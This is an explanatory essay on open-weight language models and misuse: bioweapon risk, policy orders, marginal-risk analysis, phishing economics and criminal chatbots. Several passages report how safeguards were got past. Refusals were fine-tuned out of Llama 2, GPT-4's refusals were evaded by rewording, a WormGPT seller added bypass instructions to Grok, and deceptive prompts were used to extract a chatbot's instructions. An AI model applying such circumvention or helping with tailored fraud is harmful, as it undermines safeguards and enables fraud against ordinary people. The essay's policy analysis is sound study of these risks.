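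The witness who did most to bring biology into the debate was arguing about future models and did not claim that LLaMA was dangerous. All three witnesses favoured restrictions, and nobody who published weights was there to answer them. Anthropic sold hosted access to its own model, so it stood to gain from limits on free competitors, but Bengio and Russell were academics with no such product.

### Llama 2 and the models without refusals

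Meta had released Llama 2 a week before the hearing, under a licence that listed forbidden uses. The paper *Llama 2* (2023) gave familiar reasons for openness: more people would find and fix the model's faults, and small companies could build products without paying to train a model. It also acknowledged that the model could be misused for misinformation, bioterrorism and cybercrime.

Meta had prepared this release much more thoroughly than the first. More than 350 people tried to make the model misbehave. Over several rounds, the number of prompts a tester could find per hour that drew a forbidden answer from the smallest version fell from 1.8 to 0.45. Asked for a scam email requesting $10,000, an early version wrote one about a robbery abroad, while the finished chat model refused. This addressed the senators' complaint that LLaMA would write a begging note in a son's name. Meta also tested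 whether the model could help to produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. It called the findings "marginal" but published no details of the tests. The specialists it listed as testers included experts in election fraud and misinformation, but no biologists.

Meta released the weights of both the chat model and the underlying model, which had no safety training. Within two days, somebody had posted an "uncensored" version of the smallest model, without the refusals.

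*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to tie the danger of biological weapons to open weights in particular. For the study, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, and his colleagues recruited 17 people around Boston, from complete beginners to graduate students in biology, and asked them to play terrorists who wanted the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers chose that virus because it is notorious but unlikely to cause a severe pandemic today, as most people have some immunity to its descendants. Each participant put openly malicious questions to two versions of the largest Llama 2 model, Meta's chat version and one with its refusals removed. Participants could also search the web.

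Meta's version almost always refused, while the altered version nearly always tried to help. After one to three hours, no participant had everything they needed, though one came very close. All but one found the altered model much more helpful. Removing the refusals cost about $200, compared with an estimated $3 million to $6 million to train the model. Gopal and colleagues also spent about $20 on further training with virology papers, which made no noticeable difference.

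The experiment is good evidence that refusals are a poor safeguard for a model whose weights are public. It is much weaker evidence that the model helped, since no group attempted the task with a search engine alone. Some of the participants' progress may have come from the web, and the model also invented references that wasted their time. Gopal and colleagues replied that they never claimed the information was unobtainable elsewhere. They argued that people use language models because it is easier than reading the sources, and that an easier task attracts more people. That is plausible, but their study did not measure how much easier the task became. In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, OpenAI later made it a rule for its own experiments to measure risk by how much a model improves on existing resources.

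Like Amodei, Gopal and colleagues thought that openly releasing current models arguably did not yet do more harm than good, but they were certain that releasing future ones would. Rather than a ban, they proposed making developers liable for any catastrophe that resulted from the spread of their weights and exceeded a set number of deaths or amount of damage, whoever caused it. Developers would also have to carry insurance against such catastrophes. The owners of nuclear power plants already bear this kind of liability. The rule would cover leaks and thefts as well as deliberate releases, so a developer in Meta's position after the LLaMA leak could not have avoided liability by blaming the person who posted the torrent. Insurers would charge little for a model without knowledge of biology, so the rule would have little effect on most open models.

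### The executive order of October 2023

*Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, opens by listing fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation among the harms of irresponsible AI use. Its definition of a dangerous model, which it calls a "dual-use foundation model", mentions none of these. Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters and performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of these tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards, which fits the experience with Llama 2, whose safeguards people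 had removed.

The order introduced its examples with "such as," which allowed for other serious dangers. Still, the rest of the order sorted the harms in the same way, with one set of measures for weapons and another for fakes.

| Harm | In the definition of a dual-use model? | What the order called for |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and other mass-casualty weapons | Yes | Studies of how AI could help, with a focus on biology, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA |
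| Cyberattack | Yes | Reviews of the risk to critical infrastructure, and trials of AI for defence |
| Escape from human control | Yes | Safety testing of AI systems in general |
| Fake text, images and video | No | Ways to label and detect them and to trace their origin |
| Sexual images of children or of real people without consent | No | Ways to stop AI systems from producing them |
| Fraud | No | Enforcement of existing consumer protection law, and further safeguards |

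Biden left open weights unrestricted and gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public on their risks and benefits and recommend a policy. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, took on the task. NTIA reported too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions at that time, but wanted the government to keep the option of restricting future models.

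President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, describes the order that followed on 2 June 2026, which concentrates on cybersecurity. Under it, a classified test of a model's cyber abilities determines whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then voluntarily let the government examine such a model for 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Although the two presidents disagreed about most of AI policy, both singled out models by their capacity to help with attacks rather than their capacity to deceive readers.

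### Why weapons made a stronger case

The most obvious difference is the scale of the harm. The 1918 influenza killed 50 to 100 million people. A lawmaker may well accept some extra spam in return for the benefits of open models to hospitals, students and small companies, but it is hard to name a benefit of open weights that would justify even a fairly small risk of a pandemic.

Compared with restricting misinformation, restricting help with weapons also raises much less of a free speech problem. Blumenthal had to promise that action against election fakes would not become censorship, but he made no such promise about viruses. Both parties can support a restriction on help with weapons, whereas each suspects the other of wanting to define misinformation to its own advantage.

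Partial defences also work less well against biological weapons than against spam or propaganda. A filter that stops 95% of spam makes email usable, and a propagandist needs many posts and many readers to have any effect. One successful biological attack is enough to start a pandemic, because the virus then spreads without further help from the attacker. Gopal and colleagues point out that during the Covid-19 pandemic, new variants spread around the world in weeks, while the first countermeasures took more than a year to develop and distribute. The inability to recall weights is therefore more serious too, because a developer who learns of the danger from the first attack would be too late to prevent the harm.

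Withholding weights also works better against this threat than it did against government propaganda. The biological argument is mostly about individuals and small groups who have neither the knowledge nor the money to train a large model, and restricted access is most likely to delay these people.

The evidence, however, was weaker than for spam, which OpenAI had caught customers producing with GPT-3. In 2023 the public evidence on biology was an unpublished study by Anthropic, which had a commercial interest, a projection two or three years ahead, and an exercise with 17 volunteers and no comparison group. In 2019 EFF had criticised OpenAI for listing dangers instead of assessing the risk. Anthropic had done more of that assessment and had a better reason to keep it secret, since the details might help an attacker, but outsiders still could not check its conclusion.

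Gopal and colleagues also cite an estimate that as many as 30,000 researchers already have the laboratory skills to assemble an influenza virus. If that many people could do it and none is known to have released one as a weapon, the public's safety must depend largely on few of them wanting to. A model that gave the same ability to millions more people would still add to the danger, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody who wants to use it. How much it adds depends on how many such people exist and whether written instructions can replace laboratory practice, and none of the 2023 work measured either.

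An argument about rare disasters is also hard to test by waiting. Nine months without a flood of GPT-2 spam gave OpenAI some evidence about the risk, because spammers are numerous and act quickly. But if the chance of an attack were 1% a year, there would be a 97% chance of three years passing without one, so three quiet years would be almost no evidence about whether the estimate was right. This difficulty is a reason to require stronger evidence about what models can do.

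Later evidence gives Amodei's forecast more support. The three years he gave for models to gain this ability ended in July 2026. By the end of 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues' safety report, several developers had added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. This does not show that a model can fill in every missing step, but it is far from "small today". In September 2025, Anthropic was still explaining its position to doubters in a post titled *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025).

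### From biology to hacking, 2025 and 2026

The reasons had changed considerably by August 2025, when OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI's researchers first fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, as they expected an attacker to do. The fine-tuned model still did not reach the level that OpenAI's safety policy classes as high, so the company went ahead with the release.

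This was a better procedure than the one in 2019, when OpenAI had set no threshold. It also accounted for what people do to open models after release, since OpenAI judged the altered version as well as the one it published. But the subjects were completely different from those of the research OpenAI cited before releasing the full GPT-2, which was about believable news stories, extremist writing and the detection of synthetic text.

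In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public, because the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The decision reminded many people of GPT-2. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* compares the two cases at length and notes that Jack Clark, who had handled OpenAI's communications about GPT-2, was by then a co-founder of Anthropic. It also repeats the old claim that OpenAI had declared GPT-2 "too dangerous to release".

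Anthropic had much better evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. Its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous model produced two in several hundred attempts. Simon Willison remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create excitement, but he expected the caution was justified in this case.

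Anthropic also used the delay to give the model to eleven large partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had anything similar. OpenAI had no such use for a delay, because its concern was fake news, which can't be patched like a browser.

The comparison with GPT-2 is inexact because OpenAI withheld weights, whereas Anthropic withheld hosted access to Mythos Preview as well. Most models that companies kept closed after GPT-2 were still available to paying customers, so Anthropic's decision implies that monitoring and account closures were not yet enough for a model this capable. Hosting also lets a government order a company to suspend access, which would not work for a model with open weights on thousands of private computers. The Congressional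 Research Service notes that the Trump administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities.

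## 2023 and 2024: the argument over how much open weights add to ordinary misuse

Even after the risk of biological weapons became the leading argument for restricting model weights, fraud, spam and propaganda remained the main worry about models too weak to help with such weapons. The question for those models was whether ordinary misuse was reason enough to withhold their weights.

The case for release starts from what criminals could already do without open weights. Fraudsters and propagandists had worked for years without language models, and by 2023 they could also get fluent text from hosted models. Writing seldom limited them, because they also needed victims, accounts and an audience. Spam filters and account closures also work whichever program wrote the text. If so, publishing weights adds little harm, while withholding them denies everyone else a useful tool.

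### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm that would occur if anyone could download the weights, minus the harm that would occur if nobody could. Attackers would still do some harm without the weights, because they would have hosted models, older tools and hired writers. Both estimates should allow for defenders' responses. Suppose phishing would cost a country $100 million a year without the release and $103 million with it. The marginal risk is then $3 million a year, even if criminals use the open model in frauds worth far more than that.

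In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for estimating marginal risk, which they adapted from the way computer security specialists analyse threats:

1. Name the misuse, the people who would attempt it and the resources they have.
2. Establish how much of it already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing technical and legal defences, and how well they work.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, compared with a stated alternative such as web search or a hosted model.
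5. Judge how easily defenders could deal with the addition, perhaps by using the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied these steps to seven earlier studies, each about a different misuse, and found six of them incomplete. An incomplete study could still be sound, they wrote, but it did not show by itself that open weights increased the risk. Some of the 25 authors worked at Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which publish or distribute open models, so they had an interest in a high standard of proof. But the method does not always favour release, since the same authors used it to find considerable marginal risk from open image models that people use to make fake sexual pictures of real individuals.

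NTIA, the US agency that studied open weights under Biden's executive order, adopted a similar test in July 2024. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if that risk exceeded each of three others: the risk from hosted models, the risk from other technology and smaller models, and the risk from weights already public. The last comparison is realistic, since nobody can withdraw those weights. But it also lets developers use each release to justify the next, as happened with GPT-2. NTIA saw part of this problem and wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

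### Spear phishing

One of the seven studies was about spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors a message to one victim. In *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, Hazell (2023) used OpenAI's hosted models to write a different email to each of more than 600 British Members of Parliament, drawing on their Wikipedia pages. Generating 1,000 such emails with Anthropic's hosted model Claude would have cost $10 and taken less than two hours. Hazell also tried an open model built on LLaMA. On a quick reading, its email was about as good as GPT-3.5's, though the quality varied more between attempts.

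Whether cheap text helps a criminal depends on how many different messages the crime needs. The figures below are illustrative, apart from Hazell's price of one cent per email. Suppose labour costs $10 an hour, and either kind of campaign requires $1,000 for addresses, accounts and sending.

A spammer who sends one template to a million people might take two hours to write it, which costs $20 at $10 an hour. Generating the template with a model and checking it takes 15 minutes, or $2.50. A fraudster who sends individually tailored messages to 1,000 people spends half an hour researching and writing each one by hand, or $5,000 in total. With a model, the fraudster spends three minutes checking each message, or $500 in total, plus $10 for the text.

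| What writes the messages | Spam: one template, 1 million messages | Tailored fraud: 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| A person | $1,020 | $6,000 |
| A hosted model with no effective safeguards | $1,002.50 | $1,510 |
| A hosted model whose owner closes each account after 50 messages | $1,002.50 | $1,610 |
| An open model, once the fraudster has it running | $1,002.50 | $1,510 |

The spammer saves less than 2%, which fits Prakash's prediction that spammers would not bother with language models, while the fraudster saves about three quarters. Fraud done by hand is profitable only if the average person approached yields more than $6, but with a model the threshold falls to $1.51. Hazell, like the 2018 report on malicious use, expected cheap tailoring to make ordinary people worth attacking. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024)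 estimates that AI increases phishing profits by up to 50 times.

Nearly all of this saving comes from language models in general, not from open weights. If a hosted model will write the same messages, the open model saves the fraudster no extra money. If the owner closes each account after 50 messages, the fraudster needs 20 accounts. Opening them takes half an hour each, or $100 of time in total, which the open model would save. Spending a day setting up the open model would use up most of that saving from the first campaign.

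The answer changes if hosted models refuse every time. The fraudster then has to write by hand or use an open model, and the open model is worth $4,490. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the price of generating text at 0.2 to 0.4 cents per email, which would make a campaign of 1,000 messages only $6 to $8 cheaper. The open model's value therefore depends mainly on how well the hosted safeguards work, and in 2023 they worked badly. Hazell got around GPT-4's refusals by rewording the request.

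Kapoor and colleagues credited Hazell with describing the threat clearly. But they objected that the study said little about how well email services and operating systems already stop such messages, and did not show that open models help anyone get past these defenses. They pointed out that the defenses catch phishing whether a person or a program wrote it. This is probably truer when the defenses check for dangerous links and attachments than when they check wording. A filter that looks for the same text in thousands of mailboxes finds fewer matches when every message is different, and an email that only invites a friendly reply may contain nothing to block.

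NTIA thought that help with phishing and similar deception might be the most significant way open weights aided hackers in the near term, although it called the marginal risk to cybersecurity as a whole unclear. Tailored fraud is the kind of ordinary misuse that easier writing helps most, which supports NTIA's view and makes fraud the best argument for withholding a model. But withholding a model prevents such fraud only to the extent that safeguards on the remaining hosted models also block it.

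### Disinformation

On disinformation, Kapoor and colleagues examined Musser's study of how much money language models could save propagandists. Propaganda was already plentiful before these models worked well. Musser used files released by Twitter to estimate that propagandists linked to each of ten countries had posted at least about 2 million tweets by the end of 2021. Some of these tweets came from crude automated accounts, such as ones that posted verses from the Quran.

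Kapoor and colleagues praised Musser for stating the study's assumptions but objected that it measured the cost of producing posts, not their effect. The study did not show that anyone wanted more propaganda or believed it, or that open models helped it get past the platforms' defences.

The study helps show which propagandists would gain from open weights. Suppose an operator can fine-tune an open model to match a hosted one for $600, and the hosted model's owner catches one output in a thousand. By Musser's estimate, the open model becomes cheaper once the campaign exceeds about 130,000 posts. A small operation would spend less using the hosted model, even if it lost some accounts.

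Musser's figures also weaken a common argument for release, that governments can build their own models. If OpenAI's hosted models were the only alternative, spending $4.6 million to train a private model would pay off only after about 310 million posts. A government that wanted a model only for propaganda would therefore rarely have reason to train one, and published weights would save it money. This argument applies less to a government with other uses for a language model, which may build one anyway.

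### Whether more text means more influence

Cheaper propaganda does harm only if people read and act on it. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that demand limits the consumption of false stories far more than supply does. Such stories are already free and easy to find, yet the average internet user sees very few. A small, very active group consumes most of them, typically strong partisans and people who distrust institutions. These readers can already find as many as they want. Because reading time is limited, extra stories mostly compete with existing ones.

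The three researchers apply similar reasoning to quality. Most people get their news from a few well-known outlets, so they would never see a better-written fake. AI can also improve honest journalism, and people see far more reliable news than false news. For the overall effect to favor false news, AI would have to increase the appeal of false stories 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable ones.

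They are less convincing on personalised messages. They cite studies in which tailoring political advertisements had small effects at best, and note that reaching people costs the same however well a model writes. But they also argue that models have no direct information about individual readers, which severely limits how personal a message can be. An attacker can supply that information, as Hazell did that year with the politicians' Wikipedia pages. They mention chatbots that befriend people and later feed them falsehoods, but set the idea aside as speculative.

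Narayanan and Kapoor took a similar view of propaganda, writing in *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* that generative AI gives bad actors "a cost reduction, not new capabilities". After the 2024 elections, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the large effects people had predicted did not happen and that older sources of influence had mattered more.

The argument about demand is a strong answer to the fear that large numbers of cheaply produced articles will change what a whole country believes. It is weaker for countries without a healthy press, since Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies. It also does not rule out harm within the small group that reads most of the false stories, because a rumour can lead to violence without reaching many people.

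It also barely addresses fake public support, the danger Zelikman saw in GPT-2. *Beyond Spam Bots*, from NATO's strategic communications centre, warns that language models can fabricate consensus on an industrial scale, though the operator would still need many convincing accounts. In *Societal Risks and Well-Being*, NTIA described assessments of open models and disinformation as mixed, and considered it a key question whether the volume of content could overwhelm the platforms' gatekeepers.

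The argument mostly does not apply to fraud, because a fraudster needs only one person to reply. Simon, Altay and Mercier themselves say that excessive alarm about misinformation could overshadow problems such as scams and identity theft.

### Bans, small losses and missing evidence

The owner of a hosted model can ban a fraudster. NTIA says the owner can also screen what customers send and add safety examples when customers fine-tune the model. If the weights are public, the developer cannot ban a fraudster, and the other two measures do not work reliably.

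A model's owner can ban a fraudster only after recognising the fraud. Any one of the emails in Hazell's study would seem innocent, because they looked like letters from constituents asking a politician to read an attached report. An owner who sees one account write 600 of them under different names has much more reason to be suspicious. By 2022, OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3.

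The ability to ban users also becomes more valuable as hosted safeguards improve. In the example above, an open model saves the fraudster $100 when the hosted safeguards are weak and $4,490 when they are perfect. A finding of low marginal risk in 2023 therefore partly reflected how easily people could misuse hosted models, which is not a reassuring reason to publish weights. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming, without checking their defences, that hosted models are safer.

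Small harms can also add up across many victims. Suppose open weights caused one more adult in 10,000 to lose $500 to fraud each year. A country with 250 million adults would have 25,000 more victims and $12.5 million more in losses, but few of the cases would be large enough for the police to investigate. The benefits of open weights can be just as small and scattered, such as a slightly cheaper product or an experiment that somebody can repeat, so a fair comparison must count them too. Kapoor and colleagues admit that their framework provides no way to weigh benefits against risks, so a developer cannot use it alone to decide whether to publish.

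The lack of known cases is harder to interpret. In *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, Narayanan and Kapoor thought it unlikely that malicious use was going unreported, because so many other misuses had come to light, such as a university's machine-written message of condolence to staff and students after a shooting. But a fraudster, unlike the university, has a reason to hide who they are, and the victim usually cannot tell what wrote the email. Propaganda presents a similar problem. *Generative AI Will Increase Misinformation About Disinformation*, a post on the blog beSpacific, quotes a Lawfare essay predicting that AI will make influence operations harder to identify, map and attribute.

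If language models caused an enormous rise in fraud, total losses would show it even if nobody could trace individual messages. The lack of evidence for such a rise is therefore fairly good evidence that it didn't happen, but it doesn't do much to rule out a modest increase. Estimating marginal risk also requires knowing whether criminals used open models or hosted ones, which total losses cannot show.

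### What evidence could settle

Some of the disagreement is about facts that researchers could measure. The rest is about how bad the harms are and who should bear the risk of being wrong.

| Premise | Kind of question | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted models will write the same harmful text | Empirical | How often they refuse and how soon their owners close accounts |
| Cheaper writing saves attackers little | Empirical | Plausible for mass spam, much less so for tailored fraud |
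| Existing defences work equally well on synthetic text | Empirical | Tests of filters and platforms against varied messages |
| More false stories do not mean more influence | Empirical | Studies of what people read and believe, so far mostly in rich democracies |
| Many small losses matter as much as a few large ones | Judgement about severity | How people value a stolen $500 against a rarer, worse harm |
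| The benefits of open weights justify some extra fraud | Judgement about severity | How much fraud people will accept in return |
| Restrictions should wait for proof of harm | Judgement about caution | How people weigh an irreversible release against lost benefits |

The last question is the hardest to avoid because researchers mostly study models that developers have already released. NTIA warned that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might therefore appear only after its release. It also found that models were changing too fast for it to judge whether the marginal risks of open weights outweighed the benefits overall. It advised monitoring open models but not yet restricting them, which leaves the burden of proof on those who want to withhold the weights.

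## 2023 to 2026: did the predicted spam, fraud, disinformation and abuse arrive?

Much of the predicted abuse arrived. By 2025 language models were writing about half the spam in one large sample, criminals could subscribe to chatbots that did not refuse requests, and a Russian influence operation was filling hundreds of websites with synthetic text. But a harm is a reason against publishing weights only if it grew, if offenders used downloadable text models to cause it, and if a hosted model would not have worked just as well for them. There are many figures on growth, mostly from companies that sell protection against these harms. There is much less evidence about which models offenders used.

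### Spam

OpenAI listed automated spam among its fears in 2019, and spammers have since adopted language models. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of thousands of malicious emails caught by the security company Barracuda and estimated that language models had written at least 51% of the spam by April 2025. The anti-spam developer Vipul Ved Prakash had wrongly predicted in 2023 that spammers would not use language models at all.

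Nobody can be sure whether a person or a language model wrote a given email, so the researchers needed to know how often their detectors were wrong. Almost nobody wrote spam with a language model before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a detector that flags an older email is almost certainly wrong. The researchers counted these errors to measure the false alarm rates of three detectors. They also tested the detectors on their own synthetic emails, and based their estimate on the most precise detector. All three showed a steady rise in machine-written spam after ChatGPT's release.

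Spammers seem to use the models mainly to edit their messages. Hao and colleagues found signs that spammers use them to polish wording and produce several versions of the same message. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) compares producing these versions to A/B testing, in which advertisers test different wordings to see which gets more responses. Wang's *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (2025) reports that spammers' tactics, such as false urgency, have hardly changed.

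Prakash was right that a model saves a mass mailer almost nothing in writing costs. But he missed that a model can also turn one template into hundreds of versions, which helps the messages get past filters that look for identical text, and that it can write fluent copy for a spammer whose English is poor.

The share of spam that is AI-generated can rise without any increase in the number of messages, if spammers who used to write templates by hand now ask a model for them. Counts of phishing, which overlaps with spam, suggest that something like this happened. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, recorded 3.76 million phishing attacks in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, according to its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025*. Figures in its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* add up to 2.04 million for the first half of 2026, about the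 same as a year earlier. June 2026 had the most attacks of any month in more than three years, but fewer than April 2023.

APWG counts the fake websites that people report to it separately from the email campaigns that lead to them. The campaign count fell from 81,710 to 35,583 in two quarters and then rebounded to 83,951. APWG warns that email systems sometimes block users from forwarding suspicious messages to it, which distorts the campaign count. Given these figures, an enormous rise in phishing is unlikely, but a moderate one could easily have gone undetected.

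### What security companies' figures are worth

Other estimates of AI's share differ so much that they cannot be measuring the same thing. In Hoxhunt's *Phishing Trends Report*, AI-generated emails made up 1% to 4% of reported threats for most of 2025, then 56% in December and 40% in January 2026. Kaseya's *Email Security at an Inflection Point* says 83% of phishing emails contain AI-generated content. According to ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year*, Kaseya took that figure from other "industry research".

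Unlike Barracuda's emails, Hoxhunt's had already got past a filter. According to SC Media's *AI phishing, malicious SVGs continues after surge over holidays*, the signs that Hoxhunt looks for include descriptive comments in an email's underlying code. The share may have jumped from 4% to 56% within weeks in December because one popular phishing kit started to include such comments, without thousands of criminals changing how they work.

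The security company Cofense reported that filters caught one phishing email every 19 seconds in 2025, compared with one every 42 seconds in 2024. It attributed much of the increase to AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Drives Doubling of Phishing Attacks in a Year*. APWG's phishing count rose by about 1% over the same period. A company can catch twice as many phishing emails because criminals send more, but also because it has gained customers or improved its filters.

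These companies all sell email security, and they gain when customers believe that AI has made their existing protection obsolete. Kaseya follows its 83% figure with the advice that defence powered by generative AI is "no longer optional". The companies' figures may still be accurate, and few outsiders have large collections of malicious email to study, but the estimates whose methods outsiders can examine are the most trustworthy. Barracuda has the same commercial interest, but it worked with university researchers who measured their detectors' errors and published at an academic conference. Asaf Cidon, a Columbia professor on the team, said the result was not something to panic over yet.

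None of these detectors can show whether a spammer used a hosted model or an open one. For spam, the difference probably matters little, because someone who wants 20 rewordings of an advertisement for pills can get them from any chatbot with a request that doesn't look criminal.

### Fraud losses

Reported losses from internet crime have grown, though it is hard to say how much language models contributed. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received more than a million complaints in 2025, with total losses of $20.877 billion, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). That is about 26% more than the $16.6 billion Kaseya gives for 2024.

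In 2025, the FBI separately counted complaints that mentioned AI for the first time. It received 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of the total. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of that, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The FBI acknowledges that its figures may be too low. Victims usually notice AI only when something reveals it, and nothing in a well-written email does. The FBI lists fake social media profiles, cloned voices, forged identity documents and bogus videos as uses of AI, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Most of these depend on models that generate sound or images, so the $893 million is a poor measure of losses from AI-generated text.

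Business email compromise is a better place to look for the effect of text models. In this fraud, a criminal poses as an executive or a supplier and asks an employee for money. It cost American victims about $3 billion in 2025, by IC3's count. Hao and colleagues estimated that models had written at least 14% of such emails by April 2025. If losses were in proportion, model-written emails would account for roughly $420 million a year. But many of those frauds would have happened anyway with human-written emails, so language models must have added less than that.

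Models wrote much less of this fraud than of spam, which is odd because automated writing should save the most labour when fraud is tailored. One possible reason is that these emails are often a line or two long, so a model saves little writing and a detector has little text to analyse. Established methods also still work. Attempts to obtain wire transfers this way rose by 88% between the first and second quarters of 2026, and APWG attributes much of the increase to one gang, Scripted Sparrow. The gang sends fake invoices for executive coaching along with a forged email exchange between the coaching firm and an executive, a story that criminals could reuse thousands of times without AI.

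Criminals have also begun to automate more of phishing than writing the messages. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports a nearly 15-fold increase in device-code phishing, which gets around the usual identity checks. It adds that criminals generally lack the money and computing power for the most advanced AI systems. They therefore have good reason to use free open models, but cheap hosted models would also suit them.

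### Phishing experiments

Experiments can isolate what a model adds, because researchers decide who writes each email and count how many people click on its link. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* compared GPT-4's emails with standard templates and with emails that people wrote using a set of psychological rules. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* tested emails personalised to each recipient. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested emails outside the laboratory, on about 7,700 employees of a German university.

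| Experiment | Ordinary scam emails | Best emails by a model alone | Best emails by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) | Lower than the model's | Up to 44% | Up to 79% |
| *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability* (2024) | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues (2026) | 3.9% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

The rates differ between studies partly because the participants differed. The university had warned its staff to expect fake phishing emails, so they were probably more careful than usual. Comparisons within each row are therefore more useful. Personalised emails from a model did much better than ordinary scams, and in two of the three studies emails from a skilled person did better still.

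Czybik and colleagues' experiment, which used open-weight models to write personalised emails, comes closest to what the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted after the LLaMA leak. Their program searched the web for each employee's email address and downloaded the first five results. A small Llama model picked out the passages about that person, and a DeepSeek model turned them into a profile. Microsoft's Phi model then chose a plausible fake sender and wrote the email. The researchers had fine-tuned Phi on examples from GPT-4o, a hosted model, because small open models often produced badly structured emails.

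Each email took the model about 45 seconds on one rented graphics processor and cost 3 cents. The human expert took seven minutes per email, which costs $1.17 at the $10 an hour assumed earlier for a fraudster's labour. After allowing for the difference in success rates, a click costs about 30 cents with the model and $4.80 by hand. The expert would need about 385 hours to email 3,300 people. The 2018 report on malicious use had predicted this saving.

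Employees with the longest personal profiles clicked about half as often as the others, apparently because the models wrote in generalities when they had a lot of material. The human result is uncertain because it comes from only 99 delivered emails, and the true rate could plausibly be between 16% and 33%.

The experiment measured clicks rather than thefts, and the university had set its spam filter to let the emails through. When the researchers tested the filter on the emails, it flagged only one of 3,949. It missed both human-written and machine-written emails, which bears on an argument for open release, that existing defences catch phishing whether a person or a program wrote it. But the links led to a harmless training page, so a filter that checks where links lead would have found nothing dangerous.

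The experiment shows that open models are good enough for this work, but not that criminals need them. Czybik and colleagues used local models because an attacker might want secrecy and the university's privacy rules required it. In a small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models. *From Chatbots to PhishBots?* (2023) tested hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for phishing, and noted that running a local model took significant hardware, time and expertise. By 2026 a processor rented at $2 an hour was enough. Open models had become a practical alternative for someone a company had banned, but they were not the best tool available.

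### WormGPT and its successors

WormGPT was the first well-known chatbot for criminals. Its creator advertised it on Hack Forums, an underground website, in March 2023 and opened it to customers in June. According to Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, it ran on GPT-J, a model EleutherAI had published two years earlier. WormGPT cost €60 to €100 a month, or about €5,000 for a private installation.

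GPT-J was free, so WormGPT's customers were paying for somebody else to set it up and run it. The 2019 argument that only skilled people could use published weights is therefore incomplete, because one skilled person can sell access to many people who lack the skill. But a seller is easier to stop than a published file. On 8 August 2023 the journalist Brian Krebs named WormGPT's creator, and the service closed the same day. GPT-J stayed online, and other sellers soon offered FraudGPT and similar products.

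Later sellers reused the WormGPT name. In 2025 Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, gained access to two versions advertised on another criminal forum and used deceptive prompts to extract their instructions. One version ran on Grok, a hosted model from xAI. Its seller had not altered the model, but added instructions to each request to bypass its safeguards. The other appeared to run on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Its instructions mentioned Mixtral, and its responses included technical details that match Mixtral's design.

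A chatbot's description of itself is weak evidence, though the technical details strengthen it. Even if the model was Mixtral, the seller might have rented it from a hosting company instead of downloading the weights. CyberScoop says such products are usually "cobbled together from open-source models". The Grok version shows that a criminal service can also run on a hosted model, at least until the model's owner notices and closes the account.

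It is unclear how much fraud these chatbots caused. About 7,500 people had joined the Telegram channel for the Mixtral version, but some were presumably onlookers, journalists or researchers like Simonovich. Sellers also have an incentive to exaggerate what their chatbots can do, and Cato sells products that it recommends against such threats. The market shows that some criminals wanted a model without refusals, but not that having one made them more successful.

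### CopyCop and disinformation

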